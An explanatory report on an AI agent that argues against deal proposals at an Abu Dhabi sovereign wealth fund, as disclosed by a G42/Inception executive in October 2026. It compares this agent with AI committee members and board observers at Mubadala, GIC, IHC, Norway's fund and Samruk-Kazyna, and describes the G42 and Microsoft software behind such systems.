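# AI agents that argue against investment proposals at an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund

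## What the G42 and Microsoft executives disclosed in October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Maria Sanchez described a system that examines deals proposed at an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund and produces arguments against them. Sanchez is senior vice-president for AI product delivery at Inception, an Abu Dhabi company that belongs to G42, the emirate's main AI group. She was speaking on a panel with a Microsoft executive at an investment conference in Sharjah, another of the United Arab Emirates. This account comes from a brief summary in the Arabian Post, which omits the fund's name, how the system works and any results.

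A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that invests public wealth. One of Abu Dhabi's, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), has invested for the emirate's government since 1976 and spreads its money over more than two dozen asset categories, according to the World Economic Forum's *Abu Dhabi Investment Authority*. When such a fund considers buying a company or a stake in one, its deal team writes an investment proposal that gives forecasts and reasons for the deal and asks for approval. The fund's investment committee approves, changes or rejects the deal. By the time the committee receives the proposal, the deal team may have spent months on the deal and has an obvious interest in approval, whereas Sanchez's system argues against the proposal.

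An AI agent is a program built on a language model (software that reads and writes text) that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and documents. Given an investment proposal, an agent might open the target company's accounts, look up its competitors, rework a forecast and write up its findings. A challenger agent is an AI agent that finds and argues the reasons against a proposal. The fund's system has that purpose, but it is less certain that the system is an agent, because the public description would fit an ordinary chatbot given a single instruction to list the reasons not to do a deal equally well.

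### The panel in Sharjah

The executives spoke at the ninth Sharjah Investment Forum, held on 14 and 15 October at the Al Jawaher Reception and Convention Centre under the theme "Building Adaptive Economies". Gulf News, in *Sharjah Investment Forum to explore adaptive economies*, named the organisers as the UAE Ministry of Investment and the Sharjah FDI Office, which promotes foreign direct investment in the emirate under the name Invest in Sharjah. Dubai's Arabic-language daily Al Bayan, in *Sharjah Brings Together Investors from 60 Countries* (2026), reported more than 10,000 attendees, more than 80 speakers and more than 140 events, so one panel on AI could easily have received little notice.

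The fullest report of that panel is Al Bayan's *Experts from Microsoft and Inception* (2026). The panel discussed how economies can adapt better to AI agents. Sanchez appeared with Rima Semaan, director of AI and enterprise solutions at Microsoft in the UAE. Kunal Devnani, a partner at the accounting and consulting firm EY, moderated. Al Bayan printed all three names only in Arabic script, so the English spellings of Semaan and Devnani are transliterations and may differ from the ones they use.

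Semaan talked mostly about work. She cited a recent Microsoft report that ranks the UAE first worldwide for AI use among working-age people, and argued that organisations should now redesign whole procedures around agents, with a human still responsible for the final decision. Al Bayan took its headline from her prediction that every employee will manage a group of agents. Sanchez's reported remarks were about the difference between a prototype, which a team can build in a few hours, and an application that an institution can rely on. Both speakers also gave advice on how much authority to give agents and how to supervise them.

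### Two accounts of the same remarks

Al Bayan listed the role of agents in supporting investment decisions among the session's topics, but did not report that Sanchez had described a working system. Its article does not mention a fund, a deal or a system that argues against proposals.

Al Bayan put its paragraphs on Sanchez under a subheading that translates as "AI reviews investment decisions", but they don't mention reviewing investments. They cover prototypes, security tests, staff training and the gradual granting of permissions. The writer probably worked from a longer text, or an editor cut the passage the subheading referred to, though this is a guess. The subheading makes the Arabian Post's version easier to believe, because a journalist who had heard nothing about AI reviewing investments would be unlikely to write it. It doesn't support the details, however. Only the Arabian Post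 reports that the investor is a sovereign wealth fund, that it is in Abu Dhabi, and that the system argues *against* deals rather than simply assessing them.

Other coverage of the forum adds little. Al-Ittihad's *Sharjah Investment Forum Calls for Localising Production and Adopting AI* (2026) reports that the closing recommendations included faster adoption of AI, with controls to ensure reliability and human oversight. This is a general policy statement and does not concern any particular fund. By early December 2026, no fuller account had come to light from the forum, G42, the state news agency WAM or the Sharjah news service Sharjah24, and no fund had publicly identified itself as the user.

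The evidence for the deployment is one outlet's summary of a spoken remark by an executive of the supplier, plus a stray subheading in another outlet that suggests the same thing. This is enough to think that Inception has built something of this kind for an Abu Dhabi fund, but it only weakly supports any stronger claim. Suppliers at investment forums have an incentive to present early projects as established ones.

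In July 2025 GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, released a video demonstration of its own AI tools for examining deals, including a chatbot it calls an "Agentic Devil's Advocate". According to Bloomberg Law's *Sovereign Fund GIC Uses AI 'Devil's Advocate' for Dealmaking* (2025), about an hour after someone uploads the data and background papers on a proposed investment, the software returns a detailed summary of the key issues and examples of questions to ask. GIC named and demonstrated its tool itself, whereas the Abu Dhabi fund has not commented publicly and the disclosure came from the seller.

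### What nobody has disclosed

The most obvious gap in the disclosure is the fund's name, and nothing public ties Inception's system to a particular candidate. Mubadala Investment Company is an obvious one because it announced plans in 2024 for an AI adviser on its investment committee (Kamel, 2024, *Mubadala to have an AI member on its investment committee in 2025*). By the end of 2025 it was relying increasingly on AI to screen deals, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi boardrooms more open to AI oversight than Fortune 100* (2025). Another candidate is ADIA, which manages an estimated $1 trillion and has been building up its AI expertise, according to *ADIA builds out AI investment expertise to capture opportunities of future*. What is known about Mubadala's AI therefore can't be assumed to describe this system.

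The start date is also missing, so it is unclear how mature the system is. Sanchez distinguished between a quick prototype and a dependable application, and the system she described could be either. The Arabian Post's summary would fit a fund that tried the software on a few old proposals as well as one that runs every new deal through it.

Microsoft's shareholding in G42 does not show that Microsoft supplies the language model the fund uses, because G42 has other options. It developed an Arabic language model, Jais, with the chip company Cerebras and an Abu Dhabi university. It also deals directly with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In early November 2026, G42 and OpenAI signed an agreement with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, under which Inception will connect OpenAI's models to ADNOC's data, according to Nofal's (2026) interview with Inception's chief executive for CNN Business Arabic.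 Inception evidently chooses the model to suit the client, so the ADNOC agreement does not show which model the fund uses either.

There are also no published figures on how many deals the system has examined or what came of its objections. A program instructed to argue against every proposal will do so whether the proposal is good or bad, so a large number of objections would show only that it runs. It would be more useful to know whether the committee ever changed or dropped a deal because of an objection, and whether it was right to. It is also unclear who reads the output. If the objections go to the deal team before the proposal is final, the team can fix the weak points or word the proposal to avoid them. If they go straight to the committee, they serve more as a separate case against the deal.

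### G42, Inception and Microsoft

G42 is a group of AI companies. One of them, Inception, makes AI products and agents for businesses and governments. It also trades as Inception42, the name it used in its 2026 announcements, and Ashish Koshy appears as chief executive under both names. Core42, a sister company, provides cloud computing and infrastructure.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, controls G42 as part of a business empire that Fortune (2024) put at $1.5 trillion. An Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund belongs to the government of the same emirate, so the buyer and seller are probably closely connected. The purchase is therefore weaker evidence that the software is good than a purchase by an unconnected customer would be.

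Microsoft owns a minority stake in G42. It announced the $1.5 billion investment in 2024 and said that its vice-chair and president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Because the deal supplied American technology to an Emirati company with state connections, the two firms also gave the US and UAE governments binding assurances about security and compliance with trade rules.

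The commercial ties have grown since then. In March 2025 the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) announced a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a sovereign cloud, which keeps government data under national control. Six months later Inception (2025) put seven of its products on sale in the Azure Marketplace, Microsoft's online store for business software. The products, listed in *Abu Dhabi's Inception releases Agentic AI products for Microsoft* (Shyam, 2025), have uses ranging from procurement to executive decision-making. In July 2026 Inception and Microsoft linked their platforms for building agents so that, in Koshy's words, "an agent built on Catalyst works in Copilot", and the reverse (*Microsoft and G42's Inception42 Join Forces on Enterprise Agentic AI*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Catalyst is Inception's platform and Copilot is Microsoft's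 AI assistant.

### Did Microsoft deploy the system?

The description of a challenger agent at a sovereign wealth fund came from Inception's executive, and none of Semaan's reported remarks concerned a fund. The public evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that Microsoft and G42 jointly deployed the agent, although an executive from each company was on the panel and Al Bayan's headline named the companies together.

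The best case for a Microsoft role is the July 2026 arrangement between Inception42 and Microsoft. Al Bayan's *Inception42 and Microsoft Cooperate to Move AI Agents into Live Operation* (2026), which carried WAM's account, mentioned support from Microsoft's "Forward Deployed Engineers", who help customers put software to use. If the fund's system came out of that arrangement, Microsoft staff may well have been involved. But the announcement did not name a fund, and the system could be older than the arrangement.

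Microsoft might instead have supplied only the computers. This is quite plausible given G42's commitment to Azure, but far from certain. According to Al Bayan, customers can also run Catalyst on their own premises, which a fund that guards its deal documents closely might prefer. And nobody has said that the fund's system uses Catalyst at all.

In February 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), the largest company in the UAE, added an AI observer to its board, and Fortune reported that both G42 and Microsoft backed the project. This shows that a joint deployment is possible and that the two companies have been willing to be publicly named in such work. The absence of Microsoft's name from the fund's system is therefore evidence against a joint project, but only weak evidence, because a sovereign wealth fund may insist on confidentiality that a listed company like IHC would not.

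Microsoft owns part of the group whose subsidiary described the system. It is unknown whether Microsoft also wrote any of the software, supplied the model or hosts the data.

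## How a fund decides on a deal, and where AI already takes part

Large funds turn down most of the deals they look at, usually long before a committee meets. A challenger agent's usefulness therefore depends largely on when it first reviews a deal. A sound objection in the first week may save the fund the cost of an investigation. By the last week, the deal team has done months of work and has probably discussed a price with the seller, so the same objection is less likely to succeed. Funds name the steps differently, but the purchase of a company or a large stake usually follows roughly the same course.

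### From the first lead to the years after purchase

A fund hears about deals from banks selling companies, from other investors who want a partner, and from its own staff, who look for targets in industries the fund wants to enter. Investors call this search sourcing. Nearly everyone involved gains if the deal goes ahead. The bank usually earns most of its fee only when a sale completes, and the employee who found the target hopes for the credit. A state fund can have a further reason to buy. Mubadala, for instance, is central to Abu Dhabi's effort to earn income from sources other than oil, as Kamel reported, so a deal in a favoured industry may have supporters in government before anyone has examined the company's accounts. A challenger agent has little to argue against at this point because nobody has made a case yet, but it can compare the lead with the fund's guidelines and with similar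 deals the fund rejected.

At the first screening, a senior investor reads a few pages and decides whether the idea deserves the team's time. The team wants approval, but it hasn't done much work yet and the fund loses very little by saying no. An agent's objection therefore probably has its best chance of stopping a deal at this stage. That includes good deals, and the fund might never find out it had rejected one, because investors seldom track companies they dropped this early.

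Due diligence means checking a target company's accounts, contracts, market and risks before buying it. The fund pays accountants, lawyers and consultants to do much of this work, and can't recover their fees if it doesn't buy the company. The deal team often chooses these advisers, who would like to be hired again. Due diligence may be the most useful stage for a challenger agent, because people can still check whether its objections are right, which they can't do once the work has ended. If the agent notices that the forecast relies on a single customer, for example, the lawyers can read that customer's contract.

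The team then writes the investment proposal. Its central number is usually the expected yearly return, which the committee compares with the hurdle rate, the lowest yearly return at which the fund will approve a deal. Suppose a fund pays $100 million for a company, receives nothing for five years and then sells it for $200 million, a return of about 14.9% a year. If the hurdle rate is 12%, the company has to sell for at least about $176 million, so the deal falls short if the sale brings in $25 million less than forecast. The team makes the forecast, knows the hurdle rate and wants approval, so it has a temptation to pick assumptions that clear the rate. A challenger agent can rework the forecast with less favorable assumptions and show the committee how small a change would push the return below the hurdle rate.

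At the committee meeting, members question the team and decide. They are less involved in the deal than the team is, though some may run the part of the fund that would own the company. An agent can still affect which questions they ask and how they vote, but it can't obtain new evidence unless the committee postpones the decision, and the seller may not wait.

A committee that likes a deal but doubts part of it can approve it with conditions, such as a maximum price, a smaller stake, a seat on the company's board or a guarantee from the seller against an unpaid tax bill. The deal team has a reason to prefer conditions that are easy to meet. A challenger agent's most common useful result may be a condition, since a proposal that has survived due diligence probably has no fatal flaw that everyone missed, but may well have a risk that the fund can make the seller bear. An agent could also check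 the final contract against what the committee approved.

After the purchase, the fund monitors the company and decides whether to invest more, replace its managers or sell. In GIC's *Report on the Management of the Government's Portfolio for the Year 2025/26* (2026), chief executive Lim Chow Kiat wrote that managing and selling investments contributes as much to value as buying them. The people who recommended the deal often oversee the company too, which gives them a reason to describe bad results as temporary. A challenger agent can therefore be useful after the purchase as well, for example by arguing against putting in more money.

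Investors had started using AI at several of these steps by early 2025. A Mubadala article from that time, the World Economic Forum's *How AI can redefine investment strategy and generate value for financial firms*, described uses in sourcing, due diligence and the management of companies after purchase, but acknowledged that most existing uses only made staff more efficient. It cited a survey of 30 private equity firms (firms that buy and later sell companies) with $3.2 trillion between them. Only 2% expected significant value from AI that year, while 93% expected moderate to substantial benefits within three to five years. Since 2% of 30 firms is less than one firm, the survey must have counted individual partners or weighted the answers. The article did not mention an AI committee member, although Mubadala had planned to have one in place that January.

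### Mubadala's committees

Mubadala has more than one committee that handles deals. The World Economic Forum's *Waleed Al Mokarrab Al Muhairi*, a profile of Mubadala's deputy group chief executive, describes two. The Investment Committee, of which he is a member, develops policies, sets guidelines and reviews proposed investments against the organisation's objectives. The Investment & Business Planning Committee, which he chairs, approves deals within a certain financial threshold and is responsible for business planning. Profiles published by Mubadala Capital, the group's asset management subsidiary, mention a separate investment committee for the credit and special situations division.

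None of these profiles gives the threshold amount. Larger deals presumably go to the Investment Committee or Mubadala's board, but the profiles don't state this.

The profiles show that some people are responsible for a division that proposes deals and also sit on a committee that reviews them. Al Muhairi oversees the credit division and the one for real assets, such as property and infrastructure. Omar Eraiqaat, the credit division's deputy chief executive, belongs to that division's investment committee and to the Investment & Business Planning Committee. This is a sensible way to give the committee knowledge of credit, and Mubadala may well ask members to step aside when their own division proposes a deal. Without such a rule, though, the committee's chairman and at least one other member could be reviewing a credit deal from a division they are responsible for. An agent doesn't belong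 to a division, which is one argument for having it write the case against a deal.

The threshold also limits which deals an agent can challenge. If a fund uses its challenger agent only at the senior committee, the agent won't review any deal that a lower committee can approve. Those deals are smaller, but there are probably more of them, and a team that expected strong objections would have a reason to keep a purchase just under the threshold.

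### Mubadala's AI committee member

Mubadala has discussed its AI committee member in public at least four times, and the accounts are not entirely consistent. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the group chief executive, announced it on 6 December 2024 at a conference in Abu Dhabi. According to Kamel, Al Mubarak had set a deadline of 1 January 2025 and wanted an AI member at the first committee meeting of the new year. It would help with due diligence and analysis and offer a view on every decision. He called it a consultative "co-pilot" and said it would stay out of decision-making "for the time being".

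On 15 July 2025, Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak told a conference in Pittsburgh that the fund's AI copilot was now used in the Investment Committee. The Circuit's *Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak touts fund's 'AI copilot' at conference in Pittsburgh* (2025) reports him saying that committee members and the teams pitching investments both dealt with it directly, and describing it as a tool for challenging proposals and supporting human judgment.

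By late 2025, Mubadala had more than one AI system. Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Accelerates AI Strategy with Major Economic Ramifications* quoted Al Mubarak on MAIA, Mubadala's own AI platform for investment work, and on "digital twins" of the committee's members, which imitate how they think and the questions they would ask. He added that Mubadala was creating a contrarian agent. The twins help predict what a particular member will ask, but a contrarian agent would be most useful for raising points that none of the members would have thought of.

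The fullest description comes from Waleed Al Muhairi, in an interview with Malika Kapoor that Bloomberg recorded at its Davos venue in January 2026. He said that over the previous nine months Mubadala had created an AI agent to serve as an investment committee member. Staff fed it all their investment memos. At first it worked at the level of an associate, a fairly junior investment professional, writing good summaries and checking the "football field", a chart that compares company valuations from different methods. Later the committee began speaking to it instead of typing, and telling it to argue against whatever the team had proposed. He thought it kept improving but was "not incredible yet".

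Al Muhairi's agent argues against a deal when someone tells it to. This is weaker than requiring a case against every proposal, because a committee that already likes a deal can choose not to ask for one. Al Muhairi did not say how often the committee asks.

The dates are harder to reconcile. In December 2024 Al Mubarak said that Mubadala had spent the past year developing the copilot's knowledge of the fund. In July 2025 he spoke of almost a year of implementation, which implies a start in the summer of 2024. Al Muhairi's nine months imply a start in about April 2025. The most likely explanation is that the two men were describing different versions, perhaps an early copilot and a later agent that replaced it or grew out of it. They may also have been speaking imprecisely on stage.

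None of these accounts reports that the AI member votes. Al Mubarak ruled out a part in decisions at the beginning, Entrepreneur Middle East still described the role as consultative a year later, and Al Muhairi didn't mention voting. Semafor wrote in December 2025 that Mubadala increasingly relies on AI to "make investment decisions", but this is probably loose wording for software that contributes to them. Mubadala has a commercial reason to speak well of its own AI, because it had sold an AI tool for monitoring corporate governance to three other companies, according to Semafor. Neither executive gave an example of a deal that the agent had changed.

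No account found so far identifies Mubadala as the fund in the Sharjah disclosure. Mubadala strongly resembles that fund, since its committee uses AI to argue against deals and The Circuit noted that it is an investor in G42. But Al Mubarak called the contrarian agent "our own", and none of the accounts mentions Inception. A fund might still call a tool its own if it had built it on a supplier's software, so his words don't rule Mubadala out.

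ADIA is also connected to G42, which is part of the business empire of its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. In late November 2026, ADIA's board reviewed its departments' use of AI and discussed using it more widely in analysis and investment management, according to a state news agency report in Al Bayan. The report does not mention a supplier or any software that argues against deals.

### What became of Aiden Insight

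An AI observer called "Aiden Insight" joined IHC's board in February 2024. IHC (2024) said that G42 had developed the system with Microsoft, and that it would attend meetings without a vote and offer information during the discussion. Its duties included analyzing data, assessing risk, helping with strategic planning, and monitoring ethics and compliance. Sheikh Tahnoon chaired IHC, the customer, and also controlled G42, one of the suppliers.

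A year later, on 25 February 2025, IHC announced that aleria, an AI company, had developed Aiden entirely in the UAE (IHC, 2025). IHC did not mention G42 or Microsoft, which it had credited earlier. Either aleria replaced the first version or IHC stopped crediting the earlier partners. IHC also stressed that Aiden did not depend on anyone outside the country for its data, which suggests that control over data had become a selling point and that having an American partner no longer helped promote Aiden.

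Aiden's job had also changed into something quite different from observing a board. It now had a dashboard with financial data from all of IHC's subsidiaries, and directors could question it by voice. It also produced reports, managed workflows and carried out tasks for senior executives. IHC's chief executive, Syed Basar Shueb, said that executives had adopted its recommendations, but the announcement does not describe a particular decision that changed as a result. A system that advises managers is also less suited to giving the board an independent opinion later of what they did.

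Aiden Insight 2.0 followed on 8 May 2025, according to Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025). It ran on IHC's own computers, so the company no longer needed an outside cloud service. Zawya's *IHC unveils Aiden Insight 2.0*, an IHC press release, lists the advice Aiden gave after the company's first-quarter results, which showed revenue up 41.1% to 27.2 billion dirhams. Aiden recommended better tax planning, a stronger focus on information technology and AI, continued discipline in allocating capital, and vigilance about risks in technology and energy. This advice is general enough to suit most large companies in most quarters. None of it opposes a decision the board wanted to take, though IHC may have kept sharper advice private.

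In December 2025 Semafor reported that IHC had developed a tool with G42 that monitors its board and analyses discussions in real time. The tool could be Aiden, described differently, or a separate product. If it is Aiden, G42 was still involved, or involved again, ten months after IHC credited aleria alone.

The main lesson of Aiden for the fund in the Sharjah disclosure is how quickly such a system can change. Within fifteen months, IHC had changed how it described the developer, moved the software onto its own machines and expanded the software's uses. A description from October 2026 may therefore soon be out of date.

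### Norway, Singapore and Kazakhstan

Norway's fund is the most cautious of the three about using AI in decisions, but perhaps the most enthusiastic about using it for other work. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the $2.1 trillion fund, has about 700 employees, and around half of them write their own AI tools with Anthropic's model Claude, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). They use the tools to monitor 7,000 companies for financial, environmental and social risks, prepare for meetings and rehearse contract negotiations. In the rehearsals, staff face an opponent that tests how the fund bargains but not whether it should invest.

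Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning and AI, expected agents to eventually make some limited decisions while people monitored them. The fund was not doing this yet because the tools still made errors. It already does something close to this, using AI to help decide when to trade so as to reduce its costs. Timing a trade is much easier to hand over than buying a company, because the fund makes timing decisions constantly and can soon see what each one cost, whereas a bad acquisition may take years to show.

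Chief executive Nicolai Tangen has pressed staff at Norway's sovereign wealth fund to use AI. In *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge*, portfolio manager Thomas Larsen recalled Tangen telling them to adopt it or find another place to work. Bloomberg's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Says AI Ends the Need for Climate Hires* (2025) reported that the fund also planned to use AI to pick up signals from its conversations with companies. Tangen told Reuters that an investment of millions of kroner had brought benefits in the billions. He gave no precise figures or period, and he was speaking mainly about efficiency.

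Singapore's GIC has the closest published match to the system described in Sharjah. In July 2025, GIC described a prototype "virtual investment committee member" that draws on GIC's own knowledge to ask probing questions, challenge assumptions and offer contrarian views during discussions. Axios' *CEO of Singapore's GIC warns of "valuation overshoot" in frothy market* (2025) added that the pilot could review memos and question deal teams about their analysis.

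Lim called the tool "an experiment" in Mothership's *GIC posts 20-year annualised real return rate of 3.8% in 2025* (2025) and warned about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A hallucinated objection could lead a committee to spend its meeting on a lawsuit that doesn't exist. Lim also said GIC had deployed the tool in its Fixed Income and Multi Asset department. Fixed income mostly means bonds, so the first real users may not have been the teams that buy whole companies.

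A year later, Lim's letter in GIC's annual report discussed AI at length as something to invest in but did not mention the virtual committee member. This is only weak evidence that GIC lost interest, because chief executives leave a prototype out of later letters for many reasons, including that it has become routine.

Temasek, another Singapore state investor, is also building AI agents. Its job advertisement for a *Vice President Agentic AI Platform* mentions Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Google's Gemini Enterprise as common platforms for them. The advertisement describes technical foundations and doesn't suggest that the agents take part in investment decisions.

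Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which owns many of the country's large state companies, has given AI the largest formal role. Its *First in the Region* (2025) announced on 2 October that an AI system called SKAI had become an independent voting member of the fund's board. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and draws on regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio.

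Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members, with a joining date of 26 September 2025. But it says that four members are independent, and four humans already hold that title, so SKAI is apparently a director but not an independent one. The same document requires directors with a conflict of interest to abstain. The fund's rules were presumably not written to settle whether SKAI would have to abstain from a vote on Kazakhtelecom, which runs the computer SKAI depends on.

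According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported at its first board meeting that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in nine months, to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that they would exceed the year's plan. Calculating the first figure would not have required AI. The government's account does not describe SKAI voting, objecting or questioning anyone.

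Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* says that SKAI has taken part in six board meetings since its launch, but again doesn't report a vote. Fergana News asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt. The published record doesn't rule that out, but the fund does seem to want AI in its ordinary work as well. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* reports more than 35 agents in operation, some for investment activity, and sets a target of making up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years. "AI support" could range from a full analysis to light editing of a memo.

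### Assistants, critics, observers and voters

These systems fill four roles. An assistant gathers and analyses information for the people who decide. A critic argues against a proposal or questions the team behind it. An observer attends meetings but has no vote, while a voter casts a vote that counts towards the decision.

Kazakhstan's claim to have given an AI a vote had a precedent. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* reports that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a private investment firm in Hong Kong, appointed a system called VITAL in 2014 to assess biotechnology investments on more than 50 measures of risk, and that VITAL gained a vote on investment decisions. *UAE's biggest company is adding an AI-powered observer backed by Microsoft* (Elbahrawy, 2024) describes a more modest role, quoting a managing partner who said that the algorithm helped the board make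 more "logical decisions".

| Role | System | Published part in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Norwegian fund's AI tools | Staff use them for research and preparation; AI also helps to time trades |
| Assistant | Temasek's agents | None described |
| Critic | GIC's virtual committee member | Questions teams and challenges assumptions; a prototype in 2025 |
| Critic | Mubadala's AI committee member | Argues against proposals on request; no vote reported |
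| Observer | IHC's Aiden Insight | Attends board meetings without a vote; also advises executives |
| Voter | Samruk-Kazyna's SKAI | Has voting rights; no published record of a vote |
| Voter | Deep Knowledge Ventures' VITAL | Had a vote, according to the International Bar Association |

The table classifies systems both by what they do (assistant or critic) and by their formal position (observer or voter). A system could be both a critic and a voter, though none of these funds has reported one. SKAI has the highest formal position among the state funds' systems, but in its only detailed public appearance it did the work of an assistant. Mubadala's system has no reported vote, yet the fund's committee uses it to attack proposals. A vote would add little to that job. If an agent votes against every deal because its task is to oppose, members can ignore the vote as a formality. If it votes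 on the merits, it also has to judge the case for the deal.

The system in the Sharjah disclosure belongs with the critics, though its formal position is unknown.

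## What G42 and Microsoft sell for this work

No account of the Sharjah panel names the product that the Abu Dhabi fund uses, and neither Inception nor Microsoft has identified it since, but their published product descriptions narrow the possibilities. Inception sells (In)Alpha, a finished product for investors, and Catalyst, a platform on which customers can build their own agents. Microsoft sells office software through which staff could use those agents, and a cloud service on which much of this can run.

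### (In)Alpha and the Bain partnership

(In)Alpha is for institutional investors, such as pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds. Aletihad (2026) describes the product's intended users more narrowly as investors managing mergers and acquisitions, the kind of deal the fund's system examines.

The consulting firm Bain & Company (2025) says (In)Alpha covers sourcing and screening, "diligence insights", support for the investment committee, and monitoring after the purchase. Microsoft's online marketplace entry for (In)Alpha names investment committees among the users, but lists only sourcing, screening, portfolio management and "macro insights", presumably analysis of things like growth and interest rates. Due diligence isn't listed, though the writer may have left it out because the entry is only a few lines long. A fund that wanted a challenger agent would still need to ask whether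 (In)Alpha covers due diligence, since such an agent may be most useful at that stage.

(In)Alpha takes in what G42's *Inception* calls "vast volumes of unstructured data", which usually means contracts, reports, emails and other text not arranged in rows and columns. Microsoft adds that it combines data held in separate systems. A fund might keep old proposals in one system and the results of the companies it bought in another, and an agent that could read both could check whether the fund's past forecasts came true. The companies call the product's output "insights", which could mean a paragraph, a score or a ranked list of targets, and they have not published a sample.

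(In)Alpha may eventually draw on better outside data. In October 2025, Inception signed a memorandum of understanding with Kensho, the AI arm of the financial data company S&P Global, to do joint research and develop "data retrieval agents" for investment platforms (Inception, 2025). With such an agent, a fund could compare a target's forecast with its competitors' actual profits instead of relying on comparisons the deal team picked. But such a memorandum usually records an intention, and the two companies did not mention (In)Alpha or announce a finished agent.

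Bain announced a partnership with Inception on 13 October 2025, with (In)Alpha among the first products. Inception supplies the software, and Bain supplies what Chuck Whitten, who leads its digital business, called "investor experience". Neither company explained what form this experience takes. Bain might provide the questions its consultants ask about a target, which would change what the software looks for, or it might mainly provide consultants who help a customer's staff learn to use the product. If it provides the questions, (In)Alpha would probably miss the same problems as Bain's consultants, so a fund should be careful about using it to check a deal on which Bain did the due diligence.

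### Does (In)Alpha argue against deals?

Inception, G42, Bain and Microsoft have published nothing about (In)Alpha that mentions arguing against a deal. G42 comes closest by claiming that the product reduces biases. An agent could do that by making the opposite case, but also by applying the same screening criteria to every target, which is a much more ordinary feature. Bain's "IC support" (IC stands for investment committee) is just as vague, since it could mean software that summarises a proposal for members or software that argues against it.

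This omission is some evidence that (In)Alpha had no such feature when the companies wrote these descriptions, several of which date from autumn 2025, because suppliers that have one tend to advertise it. For example, Boosted.ai, which sells research software to investors, promotes its Alfa Prime as a kind of artificial investment committee in which separate models argue for and against an investment, according to CFOtech. Inception could have added a similar feature to (In)Alpha later, or built one just for this fund.

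The fund might instead be using another Inception product. (In)ExecEdge helps executives and board members prepare for meetings, run them and follow up, and Inception has a partnership with McKinsey to develop AI for boards. (In)Genius researches and validates business strategy. Neither is specifically for investors, so (In)Alpha is the best guess among the finished products, but a custom agent built on Catalyst fits the public description equally well. The fund was probably not using Microsoft's Copilot for finance, because Microsoft announced it on 29 October 2026, two weeks after Sanchez spoke.

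G42 claims that (In)Alpha leads to faster decisions and maximises returns, but gives no figures. The available figures for Inception's products come from the companies themselves and concern other work. For instance, G42 reported a 40% gain in efficiency from using Inception's procurement software in its own purchasing. No outside test of (In)Alpha has come to light. According to Al Bayan, Sanchez told the Sharjah audience that a reliable application needs accuracy measures chosen in advance. A fund could reasonably ask Inception which measures it chose for (In)Alpha and how the product scored.

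### Catalyst, Compass and Copilot

The July 2026 arrangement between Inception42 and Microsoft joined three layers of software that customers had often bought separately.

Catalyst is the layer where a customer builds and manages agents. Inception says its Agent Builder is for "citizen AI developers", which in practice means staff who aren't programmers, and its marketplace, Agent Universe, offers ready-made agents. An analyst at a fund could presumably build a simple challenger agent with these tools in an afternoon. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Catalyst also connects to an organisation's existing data sources and builds from them a shared context that Inception42 calls an "AI Brain". This may be the most valuable part for a challenger agent. With access to the fund's old proposals, the agent can go beyond finding contradictions within a new proposal and point out,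 for example, that the same team made the same optimistic assumption two years ago. Inception promises lower costs and faster development, but again gives no figures.

Compass belongs to Core42, G42's cloud company, and provides language models and the computers that run them. In May 2026 Inception launched InceptionClaw, an assistant for executives and officials built on Catalyst. Aletihad (2026) reported that it used "Compass GPT-5.x models", so Compass apparently gives customers access to OpenAI's GPT-5 models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and Microsoft added GPT-6 models to Copilot in September 2026, but it is unclear whether Compass offers them. This matters to a fund because a stronger model will generally find more of the errors in a forecast.

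Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and Teams, so staff could use a Catalyst agent without leaving those programs. The technology blog tbreak noted that the companies had not yet said when this would be available, what licences it required or who the early customers were. The fund's system could therefore run on Catalyst without any connection to Copilot.

### From an analyst's question to the answer

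An analyst with a proposal open in Word might ask Copilot for the best reasons not to buy the company. G42 and Microsoft have published which layers connect to each other, but few technical details, so parts of this example are inferred from how such agents usually work.

1. Copilot receives the question. It may add information about the analyst's work from Work IQ, which Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* describes as the layer that tells Copilot how people work, with whom and on what content. The proposal itself is probably in the fund's Microsoft 365 account. According to tbreak, Microsoft can process Copilot's prompts and responses at its data centres in Dubai and Abu Dhabi.
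2. Copilot passes the question to the challenger agent in Catalyst, which searches the fund's data for material such as the target's accounts and earlier proposals in the same industry. The originals stay where the fund keeps them, but the agent copies the passages it needs.
3. The agent sends the question and those passages to a language model through Compass. Core42's machines have to hold the passages in readable form while the model works on them, even if only for seconds.
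4. The model replies. Often its reply is a request for another document, in which case the agent fetches it and asks again, perhaps dozens of times.
5. Catalyst sends the finished objections back to Copilot, which displays them to the analyst. Records of the exchange may remain in all three layers.

The July announcement, as carried by Al Bayan, includes a promise that Catalyst will process all data inside the UAE. That covers the middle of the sequence, but for the two ends the fund depends on Microsoft's option to process Copilot data in the country, and it would need to check that this option was switched on.

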